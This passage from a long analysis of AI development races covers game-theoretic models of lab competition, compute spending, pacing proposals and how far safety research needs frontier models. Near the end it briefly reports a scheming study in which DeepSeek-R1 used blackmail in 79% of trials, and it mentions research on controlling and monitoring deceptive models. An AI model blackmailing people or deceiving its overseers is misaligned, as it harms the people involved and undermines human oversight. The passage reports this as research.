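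- It might lose the commercial prize. Each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a given rival by about 8%, and a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55% instead of a third. This incentive is the contest.
- It bears only a third of the losses that its own speed causes, because the other two thirds fall on its rivals. This is the hazard externality.

Let V be the value of a month and N the number of labs. Each lab counts only V/N of the benefit of a month's delay. By finishing a month sooner, it gains r from discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning. Here κ measures how much a head start matters, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. A lab is content with its speed when these are equal, so

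V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A racing lab therefore rejects a month of delay worth less than that. Under a common rule, the labs count all the danger and one of them wins the prize whatever their speed, so they accept a month of delay if it is worth at least 0.25%.

### How much does each force explain?

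Gan removes the contest and the hazard externality from the model one at a time. (The 37 months in the table follow from the formula above.)

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The gap between racing and a common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap and leaves 9% for the hazard externality, which is the danger to others that each lab ignores. Removing the externality first leaves only 39% for the contest. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

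The results also depend on how dangerous full speed is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between racing and a common rule | 69 points | 21 points |
| Explained by the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Explained by the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower risk, the hazard externality explains more than half of the gap on average, so it is safer to conclude that both forces matter than that the prize explains nearly everything.

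The importance of the contest is also partly an assumption. Gan chose the value of a head start, κ, to make labs in the model spend 50% of their compute on research, rather than measuring it. The 7.5% is what the prize would have to contribute to explain that speed. If labs invested so much for another reason, such as underestimating the danger, the calculation would still attribute it to the contest. The model also leaves out the revenue labs lose when they take chips away from customers, which would be a good reason for a company like Anthropic to do less research.

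For some inputs, such as a full-speed takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces a race at 50%. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger into less time, so each extra month with dangerous models is riskier and delay is worth less. If κ keeps its original value, labs facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put everything except the 5% for safety into research. The calibration also fails if a year's pause for safety research at the start would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%; Gan assumes 40%.

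It also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the hazard externality are then enough to push labs past 50% without any contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, below this limit, but argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. If developers privately hold views like those of the median researcher, the model can explain their speed without a prize.

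A milder common rule would achieve less but is easier to imagine. If it could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe 47%. Gan also finds that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, and that labs would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published their capability findings at once.

### Do more developers make it worse?

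In Gan's model, an extra lab makes all of them race harder, whereas in Armstrong's an extra team increased the danger only if it narrowed the gap between the top two. The research share in Gan's model is 11% with two labs, 50% with three, and the maximum of 95% with four or five. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%. With more labs, each one bears a smaller fraction of the losses it causes and has more rivals to take the prize from.

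These figures assume that a new lab brings its own compute but doesn't change the total danger if research shares stay the same. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the contest has its greatest effect with three labs, and research shares can fall as more labs join. Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to five, the most Gan tried.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

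Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from achieving it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. A limit on compute could therefore help in one market and do harm in another. They conclude that mergers, regulation of resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer could each improve matters in some circumstances.

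### Can the size of the disaster become irrelevant?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the risk of an enormous shared disaster won't slow a race. Tan writes about states, but the reasoning would apply equally to two companies. Each player can deploy AGI first or let its rival do so. The first player takes the prize if the AGI works as intended, but both suffer the same ruin if it doesn't.

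Suppose that deploying an AGI costs 10 and that the AGI has a 50% chance of working. If it works, the player that deployed it wins a prize of 100. If it fails, both players are ruined and lose 100 each. The player that deploys expects to gain 50 from the prize, lose 50 from the risk of ruin and pay 10, for a total of −10. The other player expects −50, because it faces the same risk without a chance of the prize. In the second column, each player loses 200 from ruin instead of 100.

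| Expected payoff | Ruin costs 100 | Ruin costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −10 | −60 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −50 | −100 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, the payoff from deploying first is 40 higher than the payoff from following. The cost of ruin cancels out between the two, so it doesn't affect the choice. A player prefers to go first whenever the prize is above 20, but expects a net gain only if the prize is above 120, or 220 when ruin costs 200. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", and it widens as the cost of ruin rises.

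If a developer trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, a higher cost of ruin gives it more reason to hurry, so the developer most worried about catastrophe could be the one moving fastest. For example, if it gives its own AGI a 50% chance of working and its rival's only 40%, its advantage from going first is 50 when ruin costs 100, and 60 when ruin costs 200.

Tan's result depends on leaving out the last row of the table. If a player could hold back and expect its rival to do the same, both would get 0, which is better than either of the other payoffs. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy, so each player can influence who causes the risk but can't avoid it. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

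*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about states by allowing them to pause. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing makes a state's own development safe. If losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning, each state prefers to pause. A leader may pause even while its rival races, because with a big enough lead it can be careful and still probably win. When the two are close, racing is more tempting. For some levels of harm from losing control, both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone, much as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

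### Why the models disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how large the danger is compared with the rewards of speed. Gan's 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months equals an average hazard of about 0.9 a year. That is about 18 times the upper cutoff in the two-firm example, so those firms would pace. With g still at 0.5, racing would remain an equilibrium at that hazard only if a year of full-speed work multiplied a firm's profits more than sixfold, before counting its losses to its rival. A gain that large would be implausible in most industries, but a company that expects AI to improve itself might believe it possible.

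The labs in Gan's model also race because each picks one research share for the whole of takeoff and can't respond to the others. A lab can therefore speed up without its rivals speeding up in response. Gan acknowledges that labs able to adjust as they go might choose different speeds. The difference between 18 and 69 months is therefore better read as a measure of how much the labs could gain by cooperating than as a forecast that they won't cooperate.

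Who bears the loss matters as much as its size. A loss that falls equally on both players, whoever causes it, cancels out of Tan's comparison, but a penalty that only the deploying player pays does not. Tan suggests that developers pay a deposit before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To make one player as cautious as the two would be acting together, the deposit would have to be twice the loss that ruin would cause each of them. Tan accepts that nobody could pay a deposit that large against a global catastrophe, so deposits suit disasters that people would survive.

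The models also imply different responses to a serious accident that people survive. Tan expects such a warning to change little, because the winner would still take everything. In the two-firm example, an accident that raised the firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.01 to 0.03 would make pacing possible, but each firm would still have to believe that the other would join in. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue that concern among experts and the public is already making a pause more plausible. Growing concern is weak evidence for this, because their model requires concern to be high relative to what states expect to gain from winning.

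The remaining difference is whether a player can undo a decision to go faster. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can slow down at any moment, so each has a chance to respond before the other gets far ahead. In Tan's model, one deployment ends the game. Today's developers are closer to the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because a company that uses the same chips for research and for serving customers can shift them between the two. Tan's model would fit better if a system could improve itself quickly enough to give its owner a permanent lead. Developers that expect such a system soon have less reason to hold back now, because the threat of a response would not deter a rival from building it first.

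## What does compute spending show, and does it make a race faster?

People who say that AI developers are racing often point to the developers' spending on compute. That can mean any of four sums: a parent company's investment in data centres and equipment, the cost of all the compute its AI lab uses, the cost of the lab's compute for research and development (R&D), or the cost of the final training runs for the models it releases. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final training runs, so confusing two of these sums can lead to a large error.

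### Four sums that are easy to confuse

Capital spending is what a company invests in lasting assets such as buildings and chips. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, had $20.74 billion in capital spending in 2025, more than half of it on AI, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $15.8 billion on AI, 86% of its capital spending that quarter, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026).

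But part of SpaceX's capital spending supplies a competitor. Anthropic has agreed to rent some of these chips until 2029 for up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI also expects capital spending on AI by all companies to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026.

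A lab's total compute is all the computing power it owns or rents, for both research and customers. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), which draws on the company's amended listing document. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), but its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

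The best recent evidence on OpenAI's R&D compute spending comes from leaked audited accounts. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, puts OpenAI's R&D expenses for 2025 at $19.18 billion. That includes salaries, but $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks most of that paid for training models. OpenAI paid Microsoft another $6.05 billion, probably mostly for inference, which it counted as a cost of revenue. If so, R&D made up a little over 60% of OpenAI's compute spending at Microsoft.

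Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude made up at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, up from about 51% a year earlier. Spending on these uses grew about fivefold, while spending on serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold.

### How much goes to the final training run?

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI's split in 2024 was typical. They used the listing documents of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which gave the companies' spending on R&D compute but not the cost of each final training run. Denain and Wu estimated that cost from the number of arithmetic operations each run needed:

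cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10^24 operations to train on Nvidia's H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 25% utilisation, the run needs about 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu assume that utilisation in the main stage of training is usually between 15% and 35%, and the price between $1.50 and $3, so the same run could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million. They therefore repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. They also matched each company's spending to models it released about three months later, because developers pay for the research before the release.

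| | R&D compute | Final training runs (estimated) | Final runs as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion (estimated) | about $500 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out the company's video models lowers the share to 12.2%, but this figure is too low because the R&D total still includes video research. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%. MiniMax's higher share could also mean that followers can skip experiments the leaders had to run, but Z.ai doesn't fit that explanation, and three companies are too few to test it.

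The shares measure spending, not calculations. Experiments usually leave chips idle more of the time than final runs do. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 18% of the calculations in its R&D rather than 9.6%, which is still a small minority.

A rule that applies only to large training runs therefore misses most of a developer's R&D compute. If a rule had forced OpenAI to halve its spending on final training runs in 2024, it would have freed about $250 million, or 5% of its R&D compute, which OpenAI could have spent on more experiments. OpenAI would have released smaller models, but it could have kept finding better methods just as quickly. A threshold based on the size of a training run is still useful for deciding which models need safety tests, but it is a poor measure of how fast a developer is trying to advance. GPT-5,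 for example, needed a smaller training run than its predecessor.

### How much of the world's compute do the labs use?

Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, depending on how long installation takes. The labs' shares are rough estimates.

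| Lab | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Main basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Power capacity of its data centres, which it disclosed |
| Anthropic | At least 1 million | An internal OpenAI memo and one large Amazon site |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Its known data centres |
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | A guess at its share of Google's chips |
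| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 1 million | A guess at its share of Meta's chips |

OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and all five labs together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, to AI for images, biology and robotics, and to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

The labs' share of the world's compute is rising. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's total about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% and both quadrupled their compute every year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. They could then grow no faster than the world's supply of chips.

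Until then, the leading labs can get more chips by outbidding other users. The price of renting chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. A large order from one lab can therefore raise costs for its rivals, whatever the lab's reason for placing it. Higher prices also make spending a less reliable guide to speed, because a lab that pays 30% more for the same chips can't do any more research with them.

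### What can an observer infer from a lab's spending?

A lab could spend heavily on compute because of customer demand, cheap capital or fear of a rival, so two labs that each spend $10 billion a year could have different reasons.

| Use of compute | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $7 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Capability research | $2.5 billion | $7 billion |
| Safety research | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

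Both spend the same amount in total, but B spends 2.8 times as much on capability research. If progress grows with the square root of research compute, as in Gan's model, B advances about 1.7 times as fast.

This doesn't prove that Lab B is racing. It may have patient investors and a promising method, and might spend the same if all its rivals closed. Lab A could be racing if it cut its safety tests short to release a product before a competitor. An observer could tell from the split how hard each lab was pushing its research, but would need other facts to know why.

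| Further fact | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Customers are waiting, and new chips go to serving them | Customer demand |
| Orders rise when investors offer money on easier terms | Cheap capital |
| Orders jump after a rival's announcement, with no change in demand | Fear of a rival |
| The lab turns customers away to keep chips in research | It values future models more than present sales, with or without rivals |
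| The lab slows its research when its rivals have setbacks | Racing |

The last fact is the closest to the definition of racing, and OpenAI's problems in 2026 were a chance to look for it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months. If Anthropic had slowed down in response, that would have been good evidence that it had been racing OpenAI. Continuing at the same speed would be weaker evidence that it wasn't racing, because other rivals were still advancing and Anthropic might have seen a chance to pull ahead.

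Anthropic's accounts fit all three explanations. The company says customers want more than its compute can provide. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts, so it must have wanted the chips soon. It also had plenty of capital, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. And it claims it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research.

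The increase in Anthropic's compute spending is also hard to interpret. Revenue rose 47%, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Compute spending rose by about 77%. Anthropic may have done more research, prepared for more customers or paid more per chip.

The share of compute that Anthropic uses for research is more informative. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers, yet it used at least two thirds of its compute for other things while customers were asking for more. Extra capacity would probably have earned less than the average of $7, but current demand still doesn't explain why research got so much. Some of the chips may not have been suitable for serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*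 (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that some of its infrastructure could be poorly suited to its needs. More likely, Anthropic expected better models to be worth more than the sales it gave up, which is a choice a monopolist might also make.

OpenAI spent more on R&D in 2025 than its $13.07 billion in revenue, so its customers can't have paid for all of that R&D. Investors covered the rest, and they gave the company another $122 billion in March 2026, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. This shows that investors expected large future profits, but they might have expected even larger ones if OpenAI had no competitors.

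A lab can also spend more on compute while delaying work on a new model. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), even as its compute bill was growing several-fold.

### Does cheap compute make developers less careful?

The price of compute can change a developer's behaviour whatever its reasons for buying it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The winner takes a prize unless there is a disaster, which cancels the prize and harms every developer.

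Let X_p be the compute a developer uses for performance and X_s the compute it uses for safety. Its performance, p, and safety, s, are

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Here A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance that it doesn't.

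If the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely when θ is greater than α/β, and more likely when θ is smaller. To see why, suppose that each developer doubles both kinds of compute. The extra safety compute multiplies s by 2^α, but the better performance divides it by 2^(βθ). If βθ is larger than α, the second effect wins and more compute means more danger. A higher price then helps because developers buy less. (The paper's introduction states this condition the wrong way round, but its abstract and derivation agree with the version here.)

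The table shows what happens when two developers double their compute, with α and β both equal to 0.5. Each starts with a 90% chance of not causing a disaster, which gives an 81% chance that neither causes one.

| How much harder performance makes safety (θ) | Each developer's odds after doubling | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 84% |
| 1 | 9 | 81% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 75% |

This example keeps the split between performance and safety fixed, but developers in the model can change it. Jensen and colleagues find by numerical calculation that the condition still holds in the model.

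Whether cheap compute is dangerous therefore depends on θ, which the paper doesn't estimate for real systems. θ could be low or even negative for a self-driving car, because few people would buy one that performed well but crashed. It could be high for a frontier model if new abilities create new ways to cause harm that customers don't notice. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves with compute on certain tests, but acknowledge that researchers have studied how compute affects safety much less than how it affects performance.

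A small subsidy for only one developer can make a disaster more likely if θ is high enough, for the same reason that a general fall in prices can. But with a large enough subsidy, the other developers can barely compete, and the recipient can afford to spend heavily on safety. The chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100% as the recipient's compute becomes free. For a similar reason, the leader in Armstrong's model was safe when its lead was big enough.

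The effect of a subsidy also depends on who gets it. Subsidizing the more productive developer is often better than subsidizing its rival, because it widens the gap between them. Subsidizing a more cautious developer usually works only if it is much more cautious, meaning that it believes safety is far more expensive to achieve than its rivals do. If it is only slightly more cautious, the subsidy often increases the danger.

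In this model, the risk of disaster is lowest when a single developer is far ahead, but real investors have given two close rivals the means to buy far more compute. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute and compete with it, while OpenAI has raised enormous sums. Creating a runaway leader on purpose would carry other dangers, such as the harm a monopolist could do, which the model leaves out.

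### Do long contracts force developers to hurry?

By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September. That is slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

Anthropic can't easily avoid most of these payments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier $518 billion total either couldn't be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. The contract with SpaceXAI is an exception, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

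These contracts give Anthropic a strong reason to keep up with its rivals. If customers left for a better model, it would lose their revenue but still owe the payments for compute. In the short run, though, the contracts don't give a lab a reason to put research ahead of serving customers. Suppose a lab owes $10 billion for this year's compute and uses $6 billion of it for research. Halving its research wouldn't reduce the bill, but it would free $3 billion of capacity. If the lab could earn $1.50 from customers for each dollar of that capacity, it would gain $4.5 billion. A lab with customers waiting could therefore slow its research and pay this year's bill more easily. But slower research could leave it without a competitive model when it needed to fill the data centres it had ordered for 2030.

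A developer also has to order much of its compute years before it knows how much customers will want. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Executives can believe this without being in a race. If each dollar of missing capacity costs a company $2 in lost profit, and each dollar of spare capacity wastes 50 cents, the company should keep buying until the chance of running short falls to 20% (0.5 divided by 2.5). Competition strengthens the case for buying more, because disappointed customers may leave for a rival and never return. If each dollar of missing capacity might therefore cost $4, the company should accept only an 11% chance of running short. In this example, even a monopolist would build plenty of spare capacity, and a company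 with rivals would build somewhat more.

Ordinary shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic or SpaceX to go faster. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the company's legal form requires it to balance profit against a public benefit. Musk has 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, according to The Decoder. The founders of both companies could choose to slow down, but the companies would still have to pay their suppliers.

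### Limits on chips and power

Spending makes a developer faster only if it buys working chips. Space Daily reports that supplies of chips and memory are beginning to limit SpaceX's expansion, and that Musk has warned that global chip production is growing too slowly. Electricity is also a constraint. OpenAI expects its data centres to need more than 10 gigawatts of power in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In June 2026, American regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users such as data centres.

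Once the leading labs have taken most of the world's compute, their growth will depend on growth in the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling that supply every year would require capital spending to more than double annually. Starting from $1 trillion, which is almost 1% of the world's economic output, three doublings would bring spending to $8 trillion. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

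These limits slow every developer, but they don't remove the incentive to race. They may even strengthen it, because rivals can't have the chips that one lab secures. A lab that expects a shortage has reason to order early, and its order makes the shortage worse for everyone else.

### Does America's lead in compute make slowing down affordable?

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, argues that American companies could slow down without China overtaking them, although developers and politicians often claim otherwise. He thinks this is possible because the main US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than its lead of a few months in research. Labs could, for instance, cap the compute they use for R&D and continue deploying AI.

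Compute gives a research advantage even to a country that isn't ahead. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speedup is smaller than the compute ratio because researchers can't do everything in parallel. On these figures, the American lab could match the Chinese lab's speed with about 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

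Compute also determines how much AI a country can deploy. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and China uses half of its unit for R&D, the United States could match that R&D and have 8.5 units left for deployment, 17 times as much as China. If five American labs each matched China's R&D, the United States would still have 13 times as much left for deployment as China.

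Parrack adds that pacing may not slow development much. OpenAI lost weeks or months to accidents and pauses that a steadier developer might have avoided. Slower development would also give labs time to protect their models and methods from theft. Without better security, China could copy them and erase much of the American lead overnight, so the months a lab gained by hurrying would be worth little.

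The argument is weaker for a single company than for the country. If the nine-to-one ratio is right, China has at most 10% of the world's compute, so half of China's compute is at most 5%. OpenAI had 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. Matching a Chinese effort that pooled half the country's compute could therefore take a third to a half of OpenAI's compute, which is not much less than the share it already seems to use for R&D. The objections Parrack lists include China pooling its compute when the United States can't, and a failure of the export controls that restrict China's access to chips.

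An American developer's closest rivals are also American. According to an OpenAI memo, Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and OpenAI had 1.9, so OpenAI's advantage was far smaller than nine to one. If only one of them capped its research, the other could overtake it long before China did. Parrack's argument therefore weakens the case against a common rule for American developers, but it gives none of them much reason to slow down first.

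## Does it matter whether the research is on capabilities or on safety?

To judge how hard a lab is pushing its research, an observer must decide what counts as capability research. This is difficult because much of the work that makes models safer also makes them more useful.

### Where is the line?

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a strict definition of capabilities compute for a scheme in which auditors would check how companies use their compute. It covers all compute with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety, and regardless of the researchers' motives. This includes compute used for experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any use of models inside the company that helps with these. Other research must have "minimal" effects on capabilities,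 which is slightly looser than requiring none.

Under this definition, training a model to follow instructions is capability research. Researchers developed the technique partly for safety, because a model that ignores instructions is hard to control. But in 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large.

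Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is harder to classify. Suppose a team runs a frontier model for a week to find out which internal signals accompany lying. This doesn't make any model more capable, so it looks like safety research. If another team uses the findings to train a better model a year later, the research will have improved capabilities, but the company will already have classified it.

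Whether an evaluation counts as safety or capabilities research also depends on how it is used later. A team might write 500 hacking problems to find out whether a model is dangerous. If the company then trains its next model on those problems, it improves the skill the team wanted to measure. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record whether the output of each model they run is used in training. Those records would reveal some of these cases, but not the ones where a researcher remembers an idea and uses it elsewhere.

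Dean and Larsen admit that the line between capability research and other research isn't crisp, but argue that its exact position matters little as long as companies can't hide work with large effects on capabilities. Hiding such work would matter most under a limit. In their example of a company without one, 66% of compute goes to capabilities and 4% to other research, so if all the other research were really capability research, the true share would be 70%. In their example of pacing, the shares are 20% and 11%, so the true share would be 31%. If progress grows with the square root of research compute, as in Gan's model, the paced company would advance about 25% faster than it claimed.

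A strict definition makes that harder but also discourages some useful safety work. A company at its limit would have to give up other capability research to do safety work with commercial side effects, so it might skip the safety work.

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked at the same problem using test results. They combined dozens of models' scores on ability tests into one general capability score, then checked how closely the models' results on safety tests followed it. Results on many of the safety tests followed it closely. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues proposed that safety research should pursue goals that can be separated from general capability.

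A correlation between two tests doesn't show that work on one improves the other, but it does show that some safety scores would probably have risen without dedicated safety research. Those scores are therefore poor evidence of a developer's effort on safety. By 2026, proposals for pacing focused more on where resources go, though not all of them drew the line between capabilities and safety. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that IFP's proposal targets only "the most risky research", so a company could continue low-risk capability research.

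### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic has justified building frontier models partly by saying that safety research needs them. Its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* makes an argument that rests on roughly five premises:

1. Researchers learn how to make AI safe largely by experimenting on models, because theory alone is not enough.
2. Some dangers, such as sophisticated deception, may appear only in very capable models.
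3. Some safety methods, such as having models criticise each other's answers, work only if the models are capable enough.
4. Researchers who lack frontier models will therefore make discoveries too late.
5. The extra safety is worth the risk of speeding up AI development.

If all five are true, an organisation that cares about safety should build frontier models. Sam Altman made a related argument in 2023, when he wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

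Critics reply that theory and older models are enough for most safety research, while each advance in capabilities brings new dangers. On this view, a pause would give safety researchers time to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, wrote in TIME in 2023 that capabilities were vastly ahead of people's understanding of how AI systems work.

A 2026 analysis compared these views with 521 safety papers and blog posts published from 2019 to 2025, drawn from three annual reviews of the field. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 477 of them from 1 to 4 by how much the main result depended on frontier models, and found too little evidence to score the rest. A score of 4 meant the result would have been impossible to establish without a frontier model; merely using one wasn't enough.

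| Score | Meaning | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result doesn't depend on experiments with AI models | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models behind the frontier were enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Better models helped, but weaker ones also showed the result | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | The result required a frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

The most cited quarter of the work depended more on strong models, with 7.3% scoring 4 and 47.9% scoring 3. Work involving frontier labs also scored higher, but only 6.1% of it scored 4.

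Scores differed greatly between fields of research. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of those on interpretability. Most papers on evaluations scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring models had the highest share of 4s (8.9%), probably because a method for restraining a deceptive model is hard to test on a model too weak to deceive.

The scores are rough. The analysis compared only ten of them with human judgments. Five differed by one point, and the model's score was the higher one in four of those. When the analysis rescored a sample of 100 under instructions that favoured frontier dependence, 5% scored 4, compared with none under the original instructions. The finding that few results required frontier models therefore looks fairly secure, but the distinction between scores of 2 and 3 looks less reliable.

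The publication record also leaves out unpublished research inside the labs, where dependence on frontier models is probably most common. It can't include experiments that outsiders never attempted because they had no access.

The analysis is better evidence about who needs frontier models than about whether the frontier should advance. It counts a model as behind the frontier if better ones existed when the research appeared. One study of scheming behaviour scored 3 partly because DeepSeek-R1 used blackmail in 79% of trials in its main scenario. R1 wasn't at the frontier when the study appeared, but nobody could have run the experiment in 2019. The share of papers scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88% before 2023 to about 61% in 2023, when capable chat models had become widely available, and then changed little. Better models evidently made some research possible, but safety researchers could often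 wait for others to build them.

This weakens the fourth premise in particular. An organisation can also study frontier models without building any, if a developer gives it access. Anthropic also aims to set an example that other companies follow, and being slightly behind may be enough for that. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei accepts that a company can do this from second place.

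### Who pays for more safety research?

A lab that wants to do more safety research has to find the compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, the lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. As in Gan's model of three racing labs, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe.

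If a developer takes the compute for safety research from what it uses to serve customers, every new capability arrives on the same date as before, but safety researchers know more by then. If it takes the compute from capability research, the frontier advances more slowly, which on balance lowers the danger, as in Gan's racing model, but customers wait longer for better models.

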